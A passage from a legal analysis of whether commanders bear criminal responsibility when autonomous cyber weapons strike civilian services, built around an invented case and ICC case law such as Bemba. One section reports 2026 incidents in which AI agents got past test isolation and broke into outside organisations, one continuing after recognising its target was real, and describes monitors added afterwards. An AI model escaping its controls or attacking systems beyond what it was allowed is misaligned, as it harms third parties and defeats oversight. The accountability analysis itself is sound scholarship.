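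When the subordinates are soldiers, the disagreement over whether a commander shares responsibility for their crime or is guilty of neglect mostly affects how a court describes the offence and how severely it punishes the commander. It may decide the case when the subordinate is software, because a commander cannot share responsibility for another's crime unless somebody else has committed one. If the charge is neglect, a court may find it easier to accept that an unlawful result is enough, even if nobody else is guilty of causing it.

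Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the neglect view because it holds commanders to account only for their own fault. Most scholars and judges take the other view, according to a legal commentary cited by Spadaro. The neglect view doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it still requires subordinates and crimes. In the Halilović judgment, it is "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates" that a commander is responsible for failing to act.

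### Software inside a chain of command

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander's relationship with an autonomous cyber weapon "resembles and replicates" the relationship with soldiers. They base this on how armed forces are organised, not on any claim about the machine's mind. Armed forces give commanders the staff, procedures, communications and legal authority to plan operations, supervise them and correct mistakes. A soldier in that structure decides when to fire but is still a subordinate, and a program in it also makes choices within limits that others have set. On this argument, commanders command both, although they control soldiers through personal and institutional means and software through technical means.

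A commander also exercises control at two levels, by maintaining an overall framework of testing, rules and reporting, and by using it to direct particular operations. Nobody directed the strike at 02:14, so any control the general had over it must have come from the framework.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reach a similar position in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that a commander's duty to train soldiers becomes a duty to see that a system is properly designed and tested. They discuss Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which recommend targets for a person to approve, and argue that the duty to discipline should apply to the people behind such systems, partly because the systems do not decide autonomously. The general's system did decide autonomously, so that part of their argument does not apply to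 it.

### The signs of effective control

Effective control is the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to submit them to the competent authorities. The ICC held in Bemba that even substantial influence is not enough, and that formal rank is neither necessary nor sufficient. It listed ten factors that may be evidence of control but are not separate legal tests. The table applies these factors to the invented case, assuming that the general has a commander's usual powers over equipment.

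| Factor in the Bemba judgment | The general and the AI system |
|---|---|
| Official position and actual tasks | Commands the network and signed the order |
| Power to give orders | Yes, through the standing order and the system's settings |
| Ability to ensure compliance | Partial: technical limits would bind the system, but the order set few |
| Power to reassign units or change the command structure | Can move the system to another unit |
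| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline, and to start investigations | Can replace, remove and investigate; cannot promote or discipline |
| Authority to send forces into hostilities and withdraw them | Can switch the system on and off |
| Control over weapons and communications | Controls the system's tools and network access |
| Control over finances | Depends on who holds the budget |
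| Capacity to represent the forces in negotiations | Not applicable |
| Public standing as a representative of the movement's ideology | Not applicable |

Buchan and Tsagourias think most of the factors apply to software. Spadaro finds the list largely human-centred, citing ideology, outside contacts, promotion and discipline. Ideology and negotiations with outsiders matter little here, because they describe the leader of a movement like Bemba's and would fit a serving general badly, even one whose subordinates were all human. A more serious gap is that a commander cannot discipline software.

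The trial chamber also named three signs that a commander lacks control: someone else has exclusive authority over the forces, the forces disregard the commander's orders, or the chain of command is weak or malfunctioning. If only the supplier could stop the system, for example, the general could argue that the supplier controlled it.

### How much control is left after launch

A commander has the clearest control over a *supervised system*, which reports in real time and lets the commander change its instructions, abort an operation or switch it off. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that such a system is under effective control, but warn that speed and large amounts of complex data can make supervision impossible in practice. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, describes a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an AI system has recommended. It says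 commanders must answer for recommendations they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. That commander can at least refuse, and so controls whether the strike happens, even with little basis for judging it.

Control is harder to prove over a *system that nobody can reach after launch*. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, worked inside a network with no connection to the internet, so its operators could not contact it. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a prosecutor would have to prove control in each such case. If a court looked only at the moment of the strike, commanders could escape liability by cutting the link. The court could avoid this by looking at the moment of release, when the commander could still hold the weapon back. But an earlier decision in the Bemba case required control at least when the crimes were about to happen,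 so this approach suits a weapon that strikes an hour after release better than an order signed five months before the strike.

A system that acts in an unforeseen way but within its order is still carrying out that order. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that it does so differently because it processes the information differently. Its choice of target stays within the commander's framework, although the degree of control may still be in doubt. Both strikes in the invented case are of this kind, because the order covered any server the system identified as responsible.

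Buchan and Tsagourias go too far in concluding that a commander has no effective control, and therefore no command responsibility, when a system acts outside its order in pursuit of a goal of its own. Soldiers who commit war crimes often break orders, and their commander can still be liable for not stopping them. The Bemba trial chamber said only that disregard of orders may indicate a lack of control. A commander who has a working off switch, and time to use it, can still prevent the next strike. The conclusion is sound when the commander can no longer switch the system off.

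*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) derives three design requirements for lethal autonomous weapons from the commander's role. Commanders must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. The general used control poorly by not setting such restrictions, but this does not show that the general had no control, since the general could have narrowed or withdrawn the order at any time.

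Zamani considers it nearly impossible to show effective control over a system that needs no human input once activated. That is persuasive for software that cannot be recalled, but the general's system could be recalled. A commander who is asleep while soldiers commit a crime still controls them, and whether the commander knew about the crime is a separate element. If software can be a subordinate at all, the general probably had effective control over it at both strikes. The case is stronger for the second strike, because the general had nineteen minutes to stop it.

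### Whether "forces" can include software

Spadaro's main objection is that a weapon cannot be a subordinate. Article 28 refers to "forces", which in the law of armed conflict means organised armed forces, groups and units, and courts have understood the relationship between commander and subordinate as one between people. Commanders replace, withdraw and restrict every kind of weapon, but this does not make a missile a subordinate, and the same powers do not make software one.

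The missile comparison is weaker for software that chooses its own targets, since choosing targets is part of why soldiers need supervision. But this may only show that autonomous weapons need closer supervision than missiles, and it does not show that article 28 requires that supervision.

Spadaro also argues that a commander cannot, by definition, have effective control over a machine, because such control requires the ability to punish subordinates or send their cases to the authorities, and nobody can do either to a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that article 28 uses the word "repress", which the Bemba trial chamber defined with terms such as "subdue" and "restrain". A commander can repress a program's conduct by having programmers correct the fault or by withdrawing the program from use.

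In the trial judgment, the chamber said that the duty to repress includes a duty to punish, which supports Spadaro. But it also defined control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them "or" submit them to the authorities, so the ability to prevent them may be enough. The argument from punishment is therefore not conclusive, and the plain meaning of "forces" is a better reason to doubt that article 28 covers software.

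### A crime without a guilty mind

Even if software can be a subordinate, the prosecutor must still prove that it committed a crime. A crime normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty mind, and Spadaro argues that a machine cannot have a guilty mind. The Bemba trial judgment gives this argument some support, since it requires that the forces actually committed crimes. It also cites a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that the prosecution must establish the existence of "culpable subordinates".

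The first of Buchan and Tsagourias's two answers is that software can meet the mental requirement. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events, and a weapon that recognises a target and predicts its destruction has a kind of awareness. This would not help the case against the general, because the system had no information about the ambulances and was at most aware that it was disabling a hostile server.

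They prefer to read "crimes committed" in article 28 as prohibited acts, whatever the perpetrator's state of mind. They point out that a commander has to intervene before a crime is complete and need not know who the individual perpetrators are, so the duty to act cannot depend on proof of their guilt. They also give the example of a soldier who kills civilians but has an excuse, such as mental impairment. A commander who failed to prevent the killing is still punished, even though the soldier is not.

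Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for an unusual case, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. That difference is real, but it hardly explains why the commander should benefit, since a subordinate that can never recognise its own wrongdoing needs more supervision.

Honest mistakes are a bigger problem for the preferred answer. A soldier who shells a house in the reasonable belief that it is an enemy post commits no war crime, even if a family dies, so the soldier's commander has no crime to answer for. If the prohibited act alone is enough for command responsibility, the same mistake by software could make a commander liable. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that a court would have to find that the commander should have known and failed to act. That requirement protects careful commanders, but a careless one could be convicted in connection with a war crime that nobody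 had the state of mind to commit.

The prosecutor in the invented case would face a further difficulty if the server was a military objective. The charge would then have to be the war crime of launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm, and the Rome Statute requires that the attacker knew the harm would follow. Without that requirement, the crime would also cover accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

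Spadaro accepts that article 28 still applies when a human subordinate commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon and that person's superior fails to act. But because the weapon acts autonomously, its operator may lack the required intent, and then the superior isn't liable under article 28 either. Nobody operated the general's system on the night, so article 28 could apply only if somebody involved in building or configuring it committed a crime.

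Other scholars would not look for a guilty subordinate. Zamani describes a proposal by Paola Gaeta to treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary through which a person commits the crime, if that person had enough control and foresaw the likely outcome. Gabriel Hallevy suggests that code can contain an "algorithmic" guilty mind, particularly when a system attacks protected people systematically. Neither proposal fits a case in which a general foresaw no particular harm and the system disabled two servers it had classed as hostile.

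Scharf and Bazzy think judges can adapt the existing doctrine without new rules. Spadaro doubts that even a treaty amendment would help, because it would make whoever was nominally in control liable for negligence, contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished without guilt. Governments have given judges little guidance. The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons warned in 2019 against treating such weapons as human. Its members were still sharply divided in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

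### The two versions of the case

In the peacetime version, the prosecution fails at this stage on either reading, because a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. The strike that killed people in the third State was unlawful, but it was not a war crime. A prosecutor might argue that the strike itself began an armed conflict, since some lawyers hold that any use of armed force between States does so. That would be an uncertain basis for a conviction, and the prosecutor would still face all the objections that apply in wartime.

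Crimes against humanity can occur in peacetime, but they require repeated acts such as murder, under a State or organisational policy, with a civilian population as the primary target. The Bemba trial chamber said the definition does not cover single isolated acts. Disabling two servers under an order that was not aimed at civilians does not meet this definition. Command responsibility requires an underlying crime, so it does not apply here, however complete the general's control was.

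In the wartime version, a court could hold the general responsible as a commander only if it accepted both of Buchan and Tsagourias's main arguments, that software can belong to a commander's forces and that a prohibited act can count as a crime without a guilty mind. Spadaro rejects both, and that reading is closer to the text of article 28 and to existing case law. A court applying the law as it stands would therefore probably acquit the general of command responsibility without considering what the general knew.

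The same objections apply to the second strike, at 02:50. The message at 02:31 gave the general a chance to stop the system, but the software still had no guilty mind. The message also changed what the general knew, which could matter if a prosecutor charged the general directly with that strike.

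## What a commander owes when told afterwards

Under current law, a court would probably never ask what the general in the invented case knew, because it would not accept that software can be a subordinate that commits crimes. If a court did accept this in the wartime version, and each strike unlawfully hit a civilian service, it would have to decide what the general knew or should have known before each strike, and whether the general did enough about it. The general would answer that nobody can prevent a strike they have not heard of, which is a much better answer for the strike at 02:14 than for the one at 02:50.

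### Actual knowledge

A commander has actual knowledge if they are aware that subordinates are committing crimes or are about to. Prosecutors seldom have direct proof of this, so they usually infer it from the circumstances. Buchan and Tsagourias list signs that the Yugoslavia tribunal relied on, including the number and type of illegal acts, how long they went on, whether they followed a pattern, the pace of operations, which staff officers took part, and where the commander was at the time. Knowledge must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but the commander need not have known the details of each crime.

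These signs are useful when an army commits atrocities over weeks, but a single strike that takes a fraction of a second leaves no pattern to notice. Prosecutors would instead have the system's records, which can show to the second when a message reached the commander, but not that the commander understood it.

Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of a system that names each target to its commander before striking. If the named target is a civilian network and the system goes ahead, a court can infer that the commander knew. They would not infer knowledge from reports that are incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage, and they see difficulty in inferring it from a report that arrives an instant before the strike. A report that arrives afterwards can still make the commander aware that a crime has happened.

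### Notice and the duty to find out

A court can also convict a commander who did not actually know, based on what lawyers call constructive knowledge. International courts have used two versions of this standard.

The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the commander "had reason to know", meaning that the commander had information available that would have put them on notice of their subordinates' offences. General information is enough, but a commander who had none is not liable, even if a more diligent officer would have looked for it.

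Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be liable for crimes they "should have known" their forces were committing or about to commit. In 2009 a pre-trial chamber in the Bemba case read these words as a duty to find out what one's troops are doing, whether or not any warning is available. On that reading, negligence is enough for liability. The trial chamber did not address the point, so the reading has less authority than it might seem to.

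The choice of standard matters most when the commander received no information. Having a system that reports nothing protects a commander under the tribunals' standard, but is evidence against them under article 28. The table compares three kinds of unhelpful report.

| Report | Actual knowledge | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after the strike | Of that strike, if the report describes the harm | No notice of that strike, but possibly of the next | Depends on what the commander could have found out earlier |
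| Too large to read | Hard to infer | Arguable, since the warning was available | Likely, if a readable summary was feasible |
| Arrives a moment before launch | Hard to infer | Notice, but too late to act on | Depends on why the interval was so short |

The tribunals' standard is hardest to apply when a report is too large to read. A warning on page 300 of a log is available in one sense, but it hardly puts a commander on notice if nobody could have found it in time. Under Article 28, a court can avoid this problem by asking why the commander accepted reports in that form.

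Buchan and Tsagourias say that commanders cannot plead a lack of technical expertise and must question a system's output instead of treating it as reliable. They excuse a commander who looked into the matter and reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion, and they accept that nobody can foresee every way a highly autonomous system will react to an unfamiliar network. But they add that no reasonable commander would release an untested weapon, or one whose behaviour in its surroundings the commander can neither control nor reliably foresee. So the unpredictability that may excuse a commander for not foreseeing a particular strike also counts against the decision to field the system.

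### Duties before the strike

The duty to prevent a crime starts before the crime and lasts until it is complete. With soldiers, it includes training them in the law, giving clear orders, obtaining reports that operations were lawful, and removing violent men from the field. Buchan and Tsagourias adapt this list to cyber weapons. The commander must make sure that the system has passed tests, resists tampering, has limits on where and how long it operates, recognises protected targets and is supervised in real time. The commander also needs enough training to know when to step in. The commander is expected to take reasonable steps to find and correct defects before use, but not to check every line of code.

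Updates make this a continuing task. If new software distinguishes civilian from military networks more accurately and the commander fails to install it, a court could find that the commander should have known the old version was more likely to go wrong. If updates install automatically, the commander must block any that could make the system less compliant with the law. After five months of updates, the system that acted at 02:14 might differ considerably from the one the general had approved.

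A commander who cannot supervise a system can refuse to field it. The article in The Cove about the 90-second decision ends by telling Australian officers, "You can say no." Refusing is much easier while a standing order is still a draft, because no attack is under way and there is time to ask for changes. The general could have declined to sign, or signed an order that let the system act only on the military's own network.

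### The Bemba appeal

Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a commander to take "all necessary and reasonable measures", which does not mean every measure that might have helped. In 2018 a majority of the International Criminal Court's Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba because the trial judges had not properly shown that he failed to take such measures.

The majority's judgment, ICC (2018), holds that a commander is not to blame for failing to do something they had no power to do. They may consider how a measure would affect military operations, and may choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and consider what the commander knew or should have known at each point. They must also identify a concrete measure that a diligent commander would have taken, and prosecutors must give the accused notice of it. The trial judges had faulted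 Bemba for not moving his troops away from civilians, although the charges had never mentioned this.

Bemba had commanded his troops from outside the Central African Republic, where they committed the crimes. The majority said the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for a "remote commander" to investigate in a foreign country. A witness had said the inquiries depended on local authorities for access and for contact with civilians. In their dissent (ICC, 2018), two judges said they would have confirmed the conviction.

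Critics feared that the judgment would protect any commander who stays far from the fighting. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* argues that distance is a relevant fact but that article 28 contains no separate standard for remote commanders. Good communications may make distance unimportant. Judge Eboe-Osuji, who was in the majority, wrote separately that distance alone would not necessarily protect a commander.

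Amnesty International also quotes the legal scholar Miles Jackson, who says a court should ask how a commander's location affects each specific measure. This approach is the most useful for a cyber strike. The general could not send investigators to a server in the enemy State, so distance might excuse a limited inquiry. It does not excuse failing to switch off the system, which required no access to enemy territory.

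Shutting down the whole system during an attack might have exposed the network to further damage, and the appeal judgment allows a commander to take that kind of risk into account. This gives the general some protection. But the general could have suspended only the strikes on outside computers and left the system able to isolate infected machines, which would have disrupted the defence very little.

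### Whether late notice leaves only the duty to repress

The general's lawyer could argue that the general owed only the duty to repress, and that an inquiry the next morning would have satisfied it. The duty to prevent ends once the crime is complete, and the first strike was complete within a minute of the attack, before the general heard of it at 02:31.

If this is right, it may leave even less than the lawyer claims. Article 28 requires the crime to result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, and Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a failure to repress cannot cause a crime that is already over. A court that required a causal link for every duty could not convict a commander over that strike, even one who had ignored the report completely. Buchan and Tsagourias take this as support for their view that the commander is guilty only of neglect.

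The prosecutor would reply that arranging to hear late was itself a failure to prevent. The preventive measures that ICC judges have listed include securing reports on whether operations are lawful. A commander who signs an order under which news always comes too late has already given up the means of prevention. If late notice were a defence, commanders would be safest asking for later reports. Under the rule of wilful blindness, many national courts would also treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it.

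The reply is right about that incentive but wrong about which failure led to the first strike. A message at 02:15 would have come too late, because the 02:14 strike had already taken down the ambulance service. A limit on targets, or a rule that made the system wait for approval, would have prevented it. The reporting delay mattered for the second strike, at 02:50, because a message at 02:15 would have given the general 35 minutes instead of 19. Since the Bemba appeal requires a prosecutor to identify a concrete measure, a charge over the first strike would have to rest on the missing limits, and the late report could support a charge only over the second.

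A message that comes too late to prevent one strike can therefore still come in time to prevent the next. While the system is running, a report of what it has just done is also evidence of what it may be about to do. The claim that late notice leaves only the duty to repress holds only for a system that strikes once and stops.

The prosecutor's reply is also weaker if the general did not choose the reporting rule. If higher headquarters had ordered all such systems to report every half hour, the general could not have changed that rule, but could have objected to it, narrowed the order, posted an officer to watch the system, or refused to sign. The Bemba trial judges said that the measures open to a commander include insisting that a superior authority take immediate action. If headquarters rejected the objection, ordered the general to use the system anyway, and did not allow the general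 to narrow its targets, the general may well have done all that was reasonable.

If the designers set the reporting delay, whether the commander can be excused for not knowing about it depends largely on what they said. A commander who never asked when reports would arrive has no good excuse, but one who was falsely assured that they would arrive at once, and had no reason to doubt it, has made a reasonable mistake.

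### What the general knew before the first strike

The general did not know that the system was about to disable an ambulance service. Any liability for the first strike therefore depends on constructive knowledge, that is, on what the general should have known on the day of signing and in the five months that followed.

Under the tribunals' standard, the prosecutor would need to show that a warning was available to the general. A test or exercise in which the system mistook a civilian network for a military one would be strong evidence, as would a technical report of a defect. Buchan and Tsagourias say that the duty of control continues after a commander fields a weapon, so a warning that arrived in the third month would count as much as one before signing. If no warning had been available, a court applying the tribunals' standard would acquit the general over the first strike.

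Article 28 is stricter. The general could have asked the engineers whether the system checks what else a server does, and a truthful answer would have been no. But that answer shows a risk, while article 28 refers to forces that are "about to commit" crimes. Invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that one in every 100 servers the system might disable also runs a service on which lives depend. Any one strike then has a 1% chance of hitting such a service, but the chance that at least one of 60 strikes does is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

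From these numbers, the general could have known that the order might well lead to a strike on a vital service eventually, but not that the next strike would hit one. The central difficulty with the first strike is whether that knowledge is enough for liability. The words "about to" fit an approaching event better than a risk spread over months, and the Bemba appeal warns judges against hindsight. But if the order lets the system launch without approval, nobody will ever have better information about an individual strike. If courts always insisted on that information, no commander could be liable for the first harmful strike of an unsupervised system.

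The best solution is to require more than a general awareness that software makes mistakes, but less than knowledge of the particular strike. A commander who knows, or could learn by asking one obvious question, that the system cannot recognise civilian services should expect it to hit one. By that standard the general should have known, though a court that read "about to" strictly would acquit.

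### Whether the 2026 incidents were a warning

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations.

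A prosecutor could argue that these reports put every commander of such a system on notice. Buchan and Tsagourias say that media reports of a weapon's defects or erratic behaviour can mean that its commander should have known. The incidents were international news, and the Associated Press covered them in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Military officers were also discussing the risks of AI agents that summer. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that his command had not let any agents take on risk by themselves.

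The general's lawyer would reply that the incidents involved other software in other conditions. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traces them to failures in test environments that people had built, and notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic models were running with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. The general's system was operating where the general had sent it, under an order that allowed what it did, and had not left a test environment.

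The lawyer's reply is probably sufficient under the tribunals' standard. News that another organisation's agents went wrong is not information about offences by the general's own forces, unless their system used the same model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warnings about its own models. A commander who had similar warnings about their own system, however, would be on notice under either standard.

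Under article 28 the incidents count for more, because they show a reasonable commander what to ask. One question is whether the system might misjudge what kind of computer it has reached and carry on. One of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was real and continued the attack, while a newer model stopped. Another is how soon anyone would notice. Anthropic found its earliest incidents, from April, only when it reviewed old test records in July. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not detected anything. A commander therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing has gone wrong.

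The date of the order matters somewhat, because a general who signed in June 2026 could not have read these reports first. But the duty to prevent continued after the signing, so by September the general had reason to reconsider the order and ask the engineers those questions.

### The nineteen minutes

For the 02:50 strike, the general also had the 02:31 message. What the general had to do next depends on what the message contained.

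Suppose the message said that the server also handled emergency calls and that the service was now down. The general would then know that the system had hit a civilian service and that the same software was still looking for targets. That would put any commander on notice, even without certainty that another crime would follow, since the second server might turn out to be harmless. Both standards would require the general to suspend outside strikes at once.

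Suppose instead that the message read only "Hostile server disabled. Other users not identified." This does not describe an offence, so it is arguable whether it would meet the tribunals' standard. But it shows that nobody had checked for other users and that the system would strike without checking. Under article 28, a reasonable commander would ask what else the server did. If the answer might not arrive before the next strike, the commander should suspend strikes until it does, because a pause would do little harm and a wrong strike could kill people.

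The least informative message is "Attack stopped. Hostile server disabled." The general could read this as a success, and it gives no warning that would meet the tribunals' standard. Article 28 might still require the general to ask about other users, having known how few limits the order contained. The case for a duty to suspend is weaker here, particularly if the system had always reported in these words and nothing had gone wrong before.

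The message therefore created a duty to suspend under article 28 if it showed that nobody had established who else used the server, and if the general also knew that the system might strike again. It did not have to mention deaths or a crime.

The general had enough time to act in the nineteen minutes between the message and the second strike. If the general took three minutes to read the message and five to reach an engineer, it would be 02:39, leaving eleven minutes to get an answer or order a stop. Had the second strike come at 02:32, the general could have done nothing useful after the message, and the case would again depend on the limits set beforehand.

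The general might also have been asleep at 02:31 and not have known what the message said until reading it at 06:00. But a commander whose system can strike at any hour should expect messages at any hour, and should have someone awake with the authority to stop the system. Under article 28, sleeping through the message would be a poor excuse unless the general had arranged this and the duty officer had failed to act.

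Anthropic's response to its own incidents shows that an organisation can suspend a system on suspicion. It stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found records suggesting a problem, and identified the three incidents the next day. Its choice was easier than the general's, because pausing tests does not leave a network undefended during a war. But the general needed to pause only the strikes outside the network, not its defence.

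### Duties after the strike

When the message arrived, the ambulance service was still down. The duty to repress covers crimes in progress as well as completed ones. Lawyers could dispute whether the first strike was still in progress, since the attack had ended and only its effects continued. But if the general knew about the ambulances and could restore the server, restoring it had to come before any inquiry, because people could still die while the service was down.

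The next task is to find out what happened. The Cove proposes that units keep a record of each strike that an AI system recommended, naming the model, its stated confidence, the checks made and any doubts about the training data. An autonomous strike calls for a record at least as detailed. The general should also preserve the system's own records, because an update or a restart might destroy them.

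If a defect caused the strike, the commander must withdraw the weapon unless the defect can be fixed promptly. If the weapon is inside an enemy network and cannot be recalled, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there and may do unlawful harm. The warning would also reveal a military secret, so few commanders would welcome that duty.

Anthropic took comparable steps on its own systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, for most tests, the company had run automated reviews only after the event and only on a sample of records. Anthropic paused testing, added a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect, and planned an independent review. A military that only restarted its system after a strike like the one at 02:14 would be doing much less.

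The commander must also report the matter to the competent authorities if it needs investigation. Investigators can examine the conduct of the people who tested, configured and authorised the software, although the software itself cannot be prosecuted. Because the commander is one of those people, the case should go to somebody outside the commander's own command. The judges at Bemba's trial criticised his first inquiry partly because it did not examine the responsibility of commanders.

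Under the appeal judgment, a court can blame a commander for a poor inquiry only if its flaws were serious and the commander knew of them and had the practical ability and authority to correct them. Wanting to protect the army's reputation does not make an inquiry inadequate. If the engineers reported that the strike had worked as designed, without asking who else used the server, the general would be at fault for accepting the report only if he or she had noticed the omission and could have sent the report back.

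### The commander who inherits the order

A standing order can stay in force after the commander who signed it has left. Suppose the general had changed posts in the third month and a new commander had taken over the system. The new commander would have had control at 02:14 and could have withdrawn the order at any time after taking over. It is therefore no defence that somebody else signed the order, though this does affect what the new commander knew. Under article 28, a reasonable officer would ask on arrival which systems can act without approval, and would read the orders that govern them.

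The Yugoslavia tribunal held commanders liable only if they had control of their subordinates when those subordinates committed the crime, and an ICC pre-trial chamber has taken the same view. A commander who arrived the following morning would therefore not be liable for failing to act on either strike. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with that result. They think a successor who learns of past crimes involving a cyber weapon must have it reassessed, reprogrammed or retired. Even under the existing case law, a successor who knows what happened and keeps using the same system risks liability for the next strike.

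They also discuss a program that one commander plants but that takes effect only under the next. A new commander who learns of it in time must take reasonable steps to stop it. A standing order is similar because it can also cause a strike long after the person who approved it has left.

Suppose the change of command took place at 02:40. The new commander would have ten minutes before the second strike, but could use them only if the outgoing general passed on the warning. The outgoing general might escape command responsibility for that strike because he or she no longer had control at 02:50, even after signing the order and withholding the warning. A military could close much of this gap by making such orders lapse at every change of command, so that each new commander has to read the order and decide whether to sign it.

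## Who else can be held to account

Command responsibility probably fails against the general in the invented case, because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. A prosecutor could instead charge the general with carrying out the attack, or charge the people who built the system. The military could discipline its own officers, and the injured State could bring a claim against the State that struck it.

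### The general as perpetrator

The general can be charged directly even if no subordinate is guilty. The prosecutor must prove that the general carried out the prohibited act and had the required state of mind.

*Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) finds little difficulty in establishing the act. Whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack directs that attack, even if the software picks the target and hits civilians because of a fault. The general decided that attacks would happen but selected no target, so the general's lawyer could cite the Ntaganda trial judgment of 2019, in which the International Criminal Court (ICC) described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". Gaeta's view is still the better one, because a commander who orders troops to shell anything that moves in a valley also selects no particular target, yet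 nobody doubts that the commander directed the shelling.

The state of mind is much harder to prove. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". For the war crime of attacking civilian objects, the general must have meant to direct the attack and known that the target was civilian.

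ICC judges at first disagreed about whether article 30 of the Rome Statute covers people who merely accept a risk. A pre-trial chamber ruled in January 2007 that it does, but avoided relying on that idea the following year (Badar, 2009, *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*). Later judges rejected it. A ruling in the collection of the Case Matrix Network, which publishes legal tools on international crimes, says that awareness of a mere likelihood is not enough. The standard is "virtual certainty", meaning near but not absolute certainty, and the Appeals Chamber confirmed it in December 2014.

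The rejection of recklessness matters because few people who field a faulty system want it to hit civilians. A soldier who knows that it will is guilty, and one who has no reason to doubt the system is blameless. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, identifies the difficult case as the one in between, where a soldier has some reason to doubt the system and uses it anyway. That soldier is careless or reckless, but under article 30 has probably not committed a war crime.

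Jain finds that courts reduce this difficulty in practice by inferring intent from what people did. Someone who stabs another person in the stomach can hardly claim not to have foreseen the death. After a shell struck Sarajevo's Markale market in 1994, the Yugoslavia tribunal relied on the absence of military targets nearby to find that the attackers had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly. In a case about software, judges could look at test results, known limits and the precautions the commander took. They could infer intent if a reasonable commander *must* have known that the system would hit a civilian target, but not if the commander only *should* have known. The accused can rebut the inference.

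The general's first strike falls well short of near-certainty. On the invented figures used earlier, each strike had a 1% chance of hitting a service on which lives depend. The chance that at least one strike does so passes 95% only at the 299th strike, since 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ is just over 0.95. A general who expected to run the order for that long could be almost certain of hitting such a service eventually, but the near-certainty has to concern a particular attack. The commander of any long bombing campaign can be almost certain that some bomb will go astray, and that alone does not amount to an intention to attack civilians.

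The message at 02:31 helps the prosecutor with the second strike. Gaeta suggests that a person who attacks with a system that has already hit unintended targets could have the necessary intent. That would be persuasive if the general knew that the second server also handled emergency calls. But one mistake shows only that another is possible, not that it is virtually certain. The prosecutor would also have to argue that leaving a system running amounts to directing an attack, and the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions.

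Other courts may be less demanding. According to Gaeta, the Yugoslavia tribunal required intent to launch the attack but accepted recklessness about whether the target was civilian, and a Bosnian court followed that approach in 2009. Such a court could find the general guilty of the first strike if the server was a civilian object and the general knew the system could not recognise civilian services.

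A trial is also more likely in a national court, since the ICC concentrates on the gravest crimes. Jain notes that most ICC cases about the conduct of fighting involve large-scale, systematic violations. The Abu Garda case is an exception because the charges concerned a single attack that killed 12 peacekeepers.

The ICC prosecutor published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes in December 2025 and, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), recognised in it the need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility. Christine Carpenter, writing in a symposium of the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore, had found the draft policy unclear about the mental element when people use AI to commit crimes. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who appear before the court, had asked how judges might infer intent when an AI tool behaves as designed but its output is not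 fully predictable, as was the case with the general's system.

The general could be convicted as an accomplice only if somebody else committed a crime. If a staff officer had known about the ambulances and deliberately marked the server as a target, and the general had deliberately helped, both could be guilty. Nothing in the invented case suggests that this happened.

In the peacetime version there is no war crime, so prosecutors would have to use ordinary homicide law. Gaeta mentions an American driver convicted over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed two people. The driver still had a duty to supervise the car. The third State could try a similar charge against the general, but it would have to take the general into custody and overcome the immunity officials usually have abroad for official acts. The general's own State would face neither obstacle.

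### Programmers and suppliers

Engineers decided what the system checked before a strike, so they arguably influenced the choice of the ambulance server more than the general did. Gaeta nevertheless doubts that engineers can normally commit war crimes, because they usually work in peacetime and their work has no link to a particular conflict. The legal scholar Marta Bo disagrees. She argues that programmers help determine how a system applies the law and keep that control while others use it, so they could be liable if they could foresee the crime.

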